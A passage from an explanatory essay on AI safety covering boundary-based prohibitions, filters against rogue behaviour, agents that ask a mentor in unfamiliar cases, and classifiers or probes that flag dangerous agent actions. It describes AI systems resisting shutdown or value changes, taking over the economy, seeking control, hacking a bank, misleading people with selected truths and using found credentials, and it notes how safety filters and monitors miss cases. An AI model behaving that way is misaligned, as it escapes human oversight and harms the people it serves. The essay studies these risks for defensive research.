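This failure did involve a missing human concept, since a person understands that the bus has stopped so that children can get on or off safely, and that a car waiting for it is not in its way. Yet Waymo's remedy was another fixed rule, under which staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo had installed the new software in all the affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

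The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's question named the right condition and a person answered it wrongly, so the problem was not a missing concept.

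By late January, Waymo cars had received at least four violations in Austin since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March.

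NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and perception errors may have caused some of them. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. If the cars were misreading the lights, they would need better data and sensors more than a better understanding of children.

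Waymo says it is safer around school buses than human drivers are, and points out that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

Context mattered more in a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. She was on her way to an elementary school at drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company's model estimated that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

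That comparison covers only reactions, which do not depend on human concepts. It does not show whether a careful driver who saw a school, a crossing guard and double-parked cars would already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those times. RSS has a rule about limited visibility, and a designer could add a lower speed limit for streets near schools at drop-off time. But someone has to think of each such case, and there are others, such as streets with ice-cream vans.

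Caution can also cause problems. When a power failure knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic.

### A short list for general systems

An AI that can do almost any kind of work has no highway code to follow, and nobody could list all the ways it might do harm. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, thinks that a list may not have to be complete to prevent the worst outcomes. He called this idea the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* in a plan for safe AI that he published in December 2022. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

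In the plan, an AI has a detailed model of the world, which it can use to predict the course of events over a limited period. Dalrymple's hypothesis is that certain features of these predicted courses meet four conditions:

- People can understand each feature.
- Each feature has a score of zero or less, where zero means that nothing has gone wrong in that respect.
- If all the scores are close to zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will survive.
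- Keeping the scores there is feasible with technology that science can already foresee.

His analogy is that if you keep the volume below 80 decibels, you can be confident your ears are safe, even if you know nothing about music.

The features he has most hope for concern *boundaries*. A person has a boundary between what is inside them and the rest of the world, and an organisation or a community has one too, in a looser sense. Dalrymple suggests describing boundaries with a tool from probability theory called a *Markov blanket*. This is a layer of variables, M, that carries all the influence between an inside, I, and an outside, O. Once you know the state of the layer, the inside tells you nothing more about the outside:

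P(I, O | M) = P(I | M) × P(O | M)

For a person, the layer would be roughly the skin and the senses. Shooting or infecting someone breaches that layer, so a plan that involved either would get a negative score.

Dalrymple says this does not require people to "load much ethics or aesthetics" into the system. He accepts that an AI following such a rule would probably not help prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, though it could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics. He wants to prevent catastrophe first, so that people have time to work out what a good future would be.

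If the hypothesis is true, it undermines step 4 of Zhu's argument, that an AI needs its principal's representations to recognise danger in new cases. Dalrymple is optimistic partly because he thinks boundaries may be a *natural abstraction*, a category that very different minds would all form because it reflects how the world is organised. An AI with alien representations would then still have the one category the rule depends on. The rule would also cover Wei Dai's example of an AI that hacks into a bank to make money, because the bank has a boundary. The AI would not need to know whether its user thinks theft is wrong.

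But boundaries alone do not distinguish a surgeon from an attacker with a knife. Both cut through someone's skin, but the surgeon's patient agreed to it. A system that ignored consent would forbid surgery. To allow surgery, it would have to recognise when someone has really agreed, which takes some knowledge of people. It would need much less than a full model of human values, but more than the decibel analogy suggests.

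### Gaps in the list

In an online discussion of Dalrymple's proposal, one critic argued that no finite set of prohibitions could guarantee humanity's survival. His main example was an AI that takes over the whole economy and waits until people have forgotten how to manage without it. The AI then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive, and everyone dies without the AI ever crossing anyone's boundary.

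A defender of boundaries replied that the AI would have broken a promise. If people arranged their lives around its offer of support, withdrawing that support would take something from them and so count as a violation. This reply works only if the idea of a boundary expands to include promises and reliance, which are much harder to find in a physical model of the world than a person's skin.

Dalrymple has a better answer in the rest of his plan. He would keep the most capable AI confined, so it would not be running the economy, and take from it only plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, over a fixed period. People would check that each plan met the safety conditions before carrying it out. The short list of rules therefore depends on the limits on what the AI does. One summary of the plan suggests that the list might be enough for a few weeks while people look for something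 better, but that relying on it for decades would be risky.

It also matters whether an AI has to respect boundaries itself or reduce the number of violations in the world. Dalrymple has imagined a "night watchman", an AI powerful enough to stop its citizens from going to war with each other. Its score would depend on the worst-off citizen, counting violations of that person's boundaries and any lack of basic resources. An AI that had to raise this score would have a reason to seek control over anyone who might commit a violation. Dalrymple acknowledged that a single failure of such a system could be fatal.

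### When the rules themselves are dangerous

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI could faithfully follow a deontological moral theory, one built around duties and prohibitions, without being especially safe. Deontology looks like a natural choice because so many of its rules forbid harm, and a complete moral code may seem safer than a short list of rules.

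D'Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment from safety. An AI is morally aligned if it is guided largely by plausible moral rules that can be used to judge almost any action it might take. It is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. A rude, dishonest chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers is safe but not moral. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects because doing so maximises expected benefit might be following a respectable moral theory, but it is not safe. D'Alessandro argues that safety should come first when the risk is catastrophic, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction, and because nobody can be certain that an AI has the right moral principles.

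His concern extends to three kinds of deontology:

- *Moderate* theories allow someone to break a rule if enough is at stake.
- *Contractualist* theories judge actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- *Non-aggregative* theories deny that many small harms can add up to outweigh one large harm.

A rule that sounds harmless could become dangerous. Suppose an AI accepts that nobody may expose another person to serious harm without their consent. Every life involves a risk of serious harm, and nobody consents to being born, so a very literal AI could conclude that having children is wrong, a view known as anti-natalism. If it also thought that preventing a grave wrong justified some coercion, it might try to stop people from having children.

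Most people would reject the conclusion and look for an exception to the rule, but an AI without their sense of when a principle is being taken too far might accept the conclusion. This is Zhu's worry about generalisation, applied to principles instead of actions.

D'Alessandro's argument is a weaker objection to Dalrymple's proposal than to a complete moral code. Dalrymple wants rules only to prevent catastrophe, not to make an AI moral, which fits D'Alessandro's advice to put safety first. But a ban on crossing boundaries is still a deontological rule, and its designers would have to check what it implies in situations very different from the ones they had in mind.

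### Rejecting rogue options

Carlsmith also puts prohibitions at the centre of safety, but he would build them into an AI's motives. He thinks safety depends mainly on whether an AI rejects "rogue behaviour" when it has the option, and much less on whether it wants the same future that people want. Rogue behaviour includes resisting shutdown, preventing people from changing the AI's values, and taking over the world. He thinks many of the most important kinds may be fairly easy to identify and rule out in advance.

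The motives he has in mind work as filters on actions. An honest agent of this kind refuses any action it judges to be a lie, even if lying once now would prevent it from lying five times later, because it is not trying to minimise the number of lies. Similarly, an AI with a filter against seizing power would not seize power to stop other AIs from doing so. This avoids the problem with the night watchman.

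Carlsmith argues that such filters do not have to use human concepts. He imagines two AIs that behave equally honestly in training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty in every training case but not in some others. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually faces. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally may disagree about strange hypothetical cases, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie where you would trust Sally.

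His argument depends on the difference between sorting things and maximising them. A program can usually recognise an unfamiliar photograph of a cat even if its idea of a cat is somewhat odd. Small flaws in that idea would matter far more if the program had to produce the most cat-like image possible, because the search would select images whose scores those flaws inflate. Rejecting dangerous actions is closer to recognising cats, while trying to create the best possible world according to slightly wrong values is more like searching for the most cat-like image.

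This is plausible, but Carlsmith recognises that a filter can also fail when an AI works hard towards a long-term goal. If the filter blocks the easiest route, the AI may find another dangerous route that the filter allows. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. The problem is worst when the AI has many routes to power, so he also wants people to restrict its options from outside. The Go experiments show that an ordinary search can find gaps that years of normal play did not reveal.

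The filter also needs the right weight. If the weight is too low, the AI will ignore the filter when enough is at stake. If the prohibition is absolute, the AI may put avoiding any small chance of breaking it above everything else and be of little use. A car following RSS with *B* set to infinity has a similar problem.

Carlsmith's argument supports Christiano's side of the dispute for one kind of danger. Taking over a country looks like a grave step under a wide range of concepts, so an AI with quite strange categories can still recognise it as one. But many high-impact actions are not rogue behaviour. A filter against rogue options would not stop a Waymo car from driving past a school bus, as some have done, or an AI from merging the records of a father and son, because neither mistake involves seeking power or resisting correction.

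Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new cases. If an AI cares about honesty as people do, people can imagine themselves in its position and make a reasonable guess about what it will do. If it cares about schmonesty instead, they have to rely on tests, and they may not know which situations to test because they do not know where the two concepts differ. Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn a great deal by studying how AIs generalise in situations where mistakes are harmless, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to restrain an AI that is smarter than people.

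## Asking a person when a case is unfamiliar

A fixed rule protects people only from dangers that its designers thought of. In another approach, when the system notices that a case is unlike those it has dealt with before, it asks a person, its mentor, what to do. It does not have to know why the case might be dangerous, or even whether it is.

Most learning programs cannot work this way, because they learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so it has to guess unless it can ask a mentor which action to take before trying either.

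### A model of learning with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this idea into a mathematical problem. (This Zhu is Hanlin Zhu, not Alex Zhu.) An agent faces T situations, one after another. In round *t* it observes the situation xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows it the action they would take, m(xₜ). The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its payoffs:

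∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Learning theory usually adds payoffs across rounds, so good results later can make up for a bad one now. If the payoffs are multiplied instead, no later success can make up for one very dangerous round.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

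Regret = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Plaut and his co-authors set the agent two goals. As the number of rounds, T, grows, both its expected regret and the share of rounds in which it asks a question must approach zero.

They also assume that what is right in one case is nearly right in similar ones, which they call *local generalisation*. For any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

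The left side is how much safety changes if the agent in situation *x* does what the mentor would do in *x*′. The constant L sets how quickly advice about one case can go wrong as cases become less alike.

### When a few questions are not enough

If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, no agent can meet both goals. Plaut and colleagues proved that when the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In some worlds, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if local generalisation holds and the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

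To see why, suppose a million situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. The right action in each section is chosen at random, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. If L is 1, a wrong action adds only 0.000025 to the chance of catastrophe on average, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, which cut its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

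Without local generalisation, the agent can fail even when the mentor's policy is very simple. Suppose any wrong action is fatal and the mentor acts differently in one small section. An agent that rarely asks will probably not have asked about that section before it has to act there.

### When asking works

Both goals are achievable if local generalisation holds and the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. There are two versions of this condition:

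- The family has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases its policies can label in every possible combination. The situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region.
- The family has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity. An adversary may then choose the situations one by one.

A family of rules that delete any file older than some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because for any single file, some rule deletes it and another keeps it, but no rule deletes a newer file while keeping an older one. The impossible case above violates both versions, because the mentor's action can change at random between ever smaller sections.

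One of the algorithm's two parts learns to imitate the mentor. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random intervals, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. Each round, it picks a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes.

The other part is the query rule, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar stored case in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that case is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. So when the agent acts wrongly without asking, the mentor chose the same action in a case within the threshold, and the loss of safety is at most L times the threshold. An agent that will run for longer starts with a smaller threshold, so the total risk can fall as the number of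 rounds grows.

The algorithm does not use the payoffs, so the guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, and the agent does not need a concept of harm.

### The query rule in numbers

Imagine an agent that clears out old files and compares them only by the number of days since anyone opened them. It has two stored answers from its mentor, who deleted a file unopened for 400 days and kept one unopened for 30 days. The threshold is 20 days.

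| Days since anyone opened the new file | Proposed action | Nearest stored case with that action | Difference | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | Delete | 400 days | 10 | Deletes the file |
| 300 | Delete | 400 days | 100 | Asks |
| 45 | Delete | 400 days | 355 | Asks |
| 45 | Keep | 30 days | 15 | Keeps the file |

The agent asks before deleting the 45-day-old file even though it has a stored answer about a similar one. The mentor kept that file, so the stored answer is no evidence that deleting this one is safe.

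If L is 0.00001 per day, a mistake made without asking adds at most 20 × 0.00001, or 0.0002, to the chance of catastrophe. Fifty such mistakes would add at most 1%. A threshold of 10 days would halve this risk, but the agent would need about twice as many questions to cover the same range of ages.

For situations that vary along a single scale, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm with exact limits. The agent divides the scale into intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in two after heavy use. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the mentor's action changes at most four times along it. Over a million rounds, the agent can keep its regret to 0.4 percentage points with at most 250,000 questions. Over 100 million rounds, it needs at most 2.5 million questions for the same regret, so the maximum share of rounds with a question falls from 25% to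 2.5%.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still be useless. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that also have a task to perform, in a world where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so any reward the agent loses because of an early mistake counts against it. The average shortfall per round still approaches zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks questions.

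However, the limit on questions grows quickly with the number of features the agent uses to compare cases. With *n* features, it is proportional to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table leaves out the constants, so it shows how the guarantee scales, not how often a real agent would ask.

| Features | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
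|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting the agent with a set of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, since it would not have to ask about every kind of case.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of distance between cases. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models, which are possible accounts of how the world responds to its actions. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

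To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It works out how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a randomly chosen margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

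(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true world model. The constant *c* is the initial probability it gave to a "doomed" version of that model, divided by *w*. The doomed version is identical to the true model until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. If the agent initially considered the doomed version a hundredth as likely as the true one, *c* is 0.01.

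The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can make the doomed model less likely relative to the true one. With a high enough β, the agent keeps the doomed model among those it considers. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers. Its designers do not have to describe E or even think of it.

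The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, β has to be 0.9999999 to lower the bound to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while, which would raise *w*. A bigger problem is that nobody can do the necessary calculations for a realistic set of world models. The result on deferring also applies only to the long run, so it doesn't limit the number of questions in the first year.

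The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious would also avoid causing harmless events that had never happened before. But it would not simply copy its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Who decides which cases are alike

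Plaut and colleagues' approach depends on how it measures similarity. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two spots as similar. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would place them far apart.

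They also point out that the agent does not need to know this better description, as long as it can find out how far a new case is from the nearest stored one. But those distances must still be based on a suitable description, which someone or something has to supply. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build.

In the file example, suppose nobody has opened either of two files for 395 days. One is a temporary file and the other is the only copy of someone's wedding photographs. The agent compares files only by age, so it treats them as the same case and deletes both without asking. No value of L can make local generalisation true here, and the agent could not tell from its own calculations that the guarantee had failed. If the agent also compared the files' formats, the two would differ slightly, so L would have to be very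 large and the guarantee would be correspondingly weak.

The designer could add more features, such as the file's owner, its contents and the number of copies. Each one helps the agent separate files that people would treat differently, but also makes it ask more questions. With enough features, every file is unfamiliar, and the agent asks about all of them. Someone has to decide which differences should count and how much.

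If the PocketOS agent's measure of similarity had given weight to new credentials, the agent would have asked before using the access token it had found. If the measure had compared only the type of command, and the agent had deleted test volumes before, it would have gone ahead without asking.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has this difficulty too. It can respect a precedent only if its world models can represent the event. An event that people find easy to describe, such as a family losing its photographs, might be very complicated in the agent's terms. If the agent considers complicated worlds less likely, *c* will be tiny for that event, and the guarantee will be weak unless β is even closer to 1.

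An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how a system can miss a change that is obvious to people. In the game, a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so an agent could not tell whether its goal was the coin or the wall, which matters once the coin is somewhere else. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could recognise such cases and ask for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did not work well. Agents did better with a simple rule of asking for help when they had been working on a level for a while and had not finished it.

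That rule works in a game because an agent can wander around a level without harming anyone. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

### How much of Zhu's fourth step returns

Zhu's fourth step was that, to generalise robustly, a system needs its principal's representations. Learning with a mentor partly restores this requirement. To be safe, a system must not treat two cases as similar if an action that is right in one would be disastrous in the other. Separating cases that people consider alike does not make the system less safe, because the only result is an unnecessary question. So the system can have strange categories as long as they separate cases where an action is safe from cases where it is dangerous.

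This is a weaker requirement than sharing human representations. The clean-up agent only has to detect that a folder of photographs is very different from a temporary file, without knowing what a wedding is or why people keep photographs. A program that compared the files' contents might well detect the difference.

The requirement is harder to meet when the important difference is small by most other measures. Two letters might be identical except that one is from a relative who has since died. A system could detect that the senders' names differ but not ask about it, because names differ between almost any two letters. It needs some information about what people care about to know that this difference matters and thousands of others don't.

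Human-like categories would also reduce the number of questions, because if the system grouped cases as its mentor does, one answer would cover the whole group. A system with finer or stranger categories would need many more answers to be equally safe. For this approach, then, step 4 is partly true as a claim about safety and more convincing as a claim about how many questions the system must ask. If a mentor can answer a great many questions, the system needs to know much less about people.

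### Caution in language models

An agent built on a language model has usually seen too much text for anyone to list its past cases and measure how different a new one is. Researchers have therefore tried other signs that a model needs help, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. Plaut and two colleagues tested this sign in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (2025). Before the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant, these probabilities matched how often the answers were right. After that training they no longer matched, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct.

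A developer could use a model's stated confidence to send its least confident answers to a person. The developer would have to base the cut-off on test results, since a model that states 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. But multiple-choice questions have a correct answer, and a model can be certain about the facts without having considered whether its principal would object. For example, Wei Dai's imaginary AI that hacks a bank could be quite sure the hack would work.

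Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tried a more direct method in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, also from 2025. They found that language-model agents tended to act even when there was danger. They then added a prompt instruction telling the agent that it could quit, and should if it could not rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised safety by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. They tested quitting instead of asking because it was unclear who the mentor should be.

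The instruction to think about negative consequences takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth using. But it does not show that a system can be safe just by noticing unfamiliar cases, because the model has learned what people count as negative from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Mentors, workloads and delays

The theorems guarantee only that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too while still having almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists it may be better not to build the system.

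Their model also assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. A person answering the 200th question of the day may be less careful than they were in the morning. The right answer can also change. If a new law required a company to keep its records for seven years, the clean-up agent would go on deleting old ones without asking, because its stored answers would make them look familiar. A developer could prevent this by making stored answers expire, but the agent would then ask more questions.

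What the agent asks also matters. In both models the mentor chooses the action, but an agent in everyday use often proposes one and asks for approval. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have carried it out themselves. A database administrator who would not think of chaining five unusual commands might approve them one at a time.

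The workload depends on how many agents share a mentor. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day and ask about 1% of them. Answering those 10,000 daily questions at a minute each would take about 21 people working eight hours a day. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical if each supervisor has too many agents, but he argues that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work unless people can supervise them at least partly.

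Users who tire of questions may also tell an agent to stop asking, and the agent may apply that instruction too broadly, as happened in the *Memory Trap* test.

Finally, in the models, the answer arrives before anything else happens. A real agent may have to wait minutes or hours, and the situation can get worse in the meantime. If an agent notices an intruder copying a company's files at night, asking whether to disconnect the server and waiting until morning could be the worst choice available. The agent therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always fall back on an action that will not cause a catastrophe, such as doing nothing. They prove that it can still learn to perform optimally in the long run, although under stronger assumptions than an agent with a mentor needs. A designer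 has to check that such an action exists for the task. A clean-up agent can leave the file alone, but a car on a motorway may be in danger whether it stops or keeps going.

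## Learning from human data what people count as dangerous

An agent could ask its mentor far fewer questions if it could predict most of the answers. Christiano thought in 2018 that this was achievable. He complained that the AIs Zhu feared seemed worse than existing machine learning at predicting "which of these cases would a human consider potentially catastrophic". Wei Dai asked whether he meant a system that already existed or one that people could build with the technology of the time.

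Developers can now build such a predictor by having people label actions as dangerous or harmless and training a classifier to reproduce the labels. They can also describe an action to a language model and ask how dangerous it is, relying on what the model has learned from human writing about accidents, crimes and regrets. Either method produces a model of human judgment that predicts a person's verdict but may not reach it the way the person would. Some companies already use such predictors to decide when a coding agent must ask for permission.

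### The oracle

Christiano set out the general problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), where he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

The agent works in episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, developers can show any transcript, real or invented, to an *oracle*, which decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality tester. It should call a transcript catastrophic only if two things are true:

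- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The agent's observations were plausible, so people had a right to expect it to handle them.

Once the agent is in use, it has to act without the oracle because a person could not review each action in time. A single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure, so Christiano judges a learning method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it earns if none happens.

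If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, developers could simply run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever the oracle found a catastrophe, they would add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This process must eventually end if the agent is a competent learner, but it could take impossibly long. If an environment can respond in ten ways at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try.

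Christiano's more practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, a second AI that invents situations and earns a reward when the agent's response is catastrophic. The agent starts a real episode only after surviving a set number of these games in a row. For an agent that clears out old files, the adversary might invent a folder where the only copy of a family's photographs looks like leftover temporary files. Surviving is limited evidence of safety, though, because an adversary that could win 3% of games would lose 100 in a row about 5% of the time, and real users may create situations it would never invent. Christiano did not believe this approach could work on its own.

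In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, researchers tried this kind of training with people as the adversaries. They took a classifier that filtered a model's outputs and trained it on examples that had fooled it. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. That is a real improvement, but a determined person could still beat the filter within an hour, so it fell far short of never failing.

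A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out a difficulty with the oracle. The set-up assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. This would be false if the oracle looked only at outcomes, because an environment could produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle therefore has to evaluate the agent's decision, which takes more judgement than noticing that something has gone wrong. This probably means determining whether the agent could have known that it would cause harm.

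### How well models judge what agents have done

Researchers usually test predictors of human risk judgement on records of AI agents at work. People label each record safe or unsafe, and a language model tries to match their labels. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested ten general-purpose models on R-Judge, an older set of such records, and on 2,293 new ones covering 29 kinds of application. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking agreed with the human labels on 81% of the R-Judge records.

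Luo and colleagues then gave the model a memory of labelled records, each with a written explanation of its label. For every new record, the model received the three most similar ones. Its accuracy rose to 96.1%, compared with an average of 95.7% for a single human annotator. Accuracy was only 83% when the three examples were chosen at random, and also when they were similar but had no explanations. Step-by-step reasoning without any examples lowered accuracy to 78%, because the model gave too much weight to unlikely risks.

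The examples also helped models adopt a particular standard. Annotators had labelled the ambiguous records twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more with the strict labels (83% against 74%) and GPT-4.1 with the lenient ones (90% against 78%). With examples from the relevant set, each model improved on both. This is encouraging for high-impact calibration, which is about one principal's opinion, because it suggests that labelled cases can shift a model's standard. But the examples came from the same collection as the test records, so these results are weak evidence of how models would judge unfamiliar cases.

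The scores were much lower on a harder test, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,000 records about eight times as long as R-Judge's. In some, a risk introduced early takes effect only several steps later. An AI system generated the records, and five people reviewed all the labels. The miss rates and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

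| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 2% |
| AgentDoG, a guard model based on Qwen3-4B | 11% | 61% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest miss rate in the table because it labels almost everything unsafe. GPT-5.4 is much more discriminating, but it still flags two in five harmless records. These models worked without retrieved examples, which might have improved their scores. They also had the advantage of seeing the whole record, including what happened after the dangerous action, while an agent has to recognise the danger before acting.

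Other comparisons with human labels also show more false alarms than misses. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one person checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts on agents that used stored memories. The model missed two of the 177 responses that the person considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 112 of the other 678.

Models do better at rating how severe a problem is. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), people and models scored 80 examples from 1 to 5. The correlation between a model's scores and a person's was 0.82 for final answers, slightly higher than the 0.78 between two people. The sample is small, but the result suggests that disagreement among people limits how well any predictor can do.

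### Reading the stakes from a model's activations

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If they already distinguish grave situations from trivial ones, developers can make the judgement with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations, instead of a second model.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The researchers then tested the probes on six datasets that differed from the training examples, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations in which an AI used software tools.

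On average, the best probes had a better than 91% chance of ranking a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same text, while using about a millionth of the computing power. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved the probe further.

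A detector can have a high average ranking score and still miss many high-stakes cases. When McKenzie and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. At these rates, if an agent proposed 1,000 actions and five were high-stakes, the probe would catch about two of the five and raise about ten false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and having a larger model examine the cases where the probe's output is least certain.

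The test was also easier than real use because the researchers left out cases that GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, classed as ambiguous or uncertain. They checked some labels by hand and found that people largely agreed with them. But a probe trained on these labels learns to predict what GPT-4o would label high-stakes, which only approximates what any particular person would.

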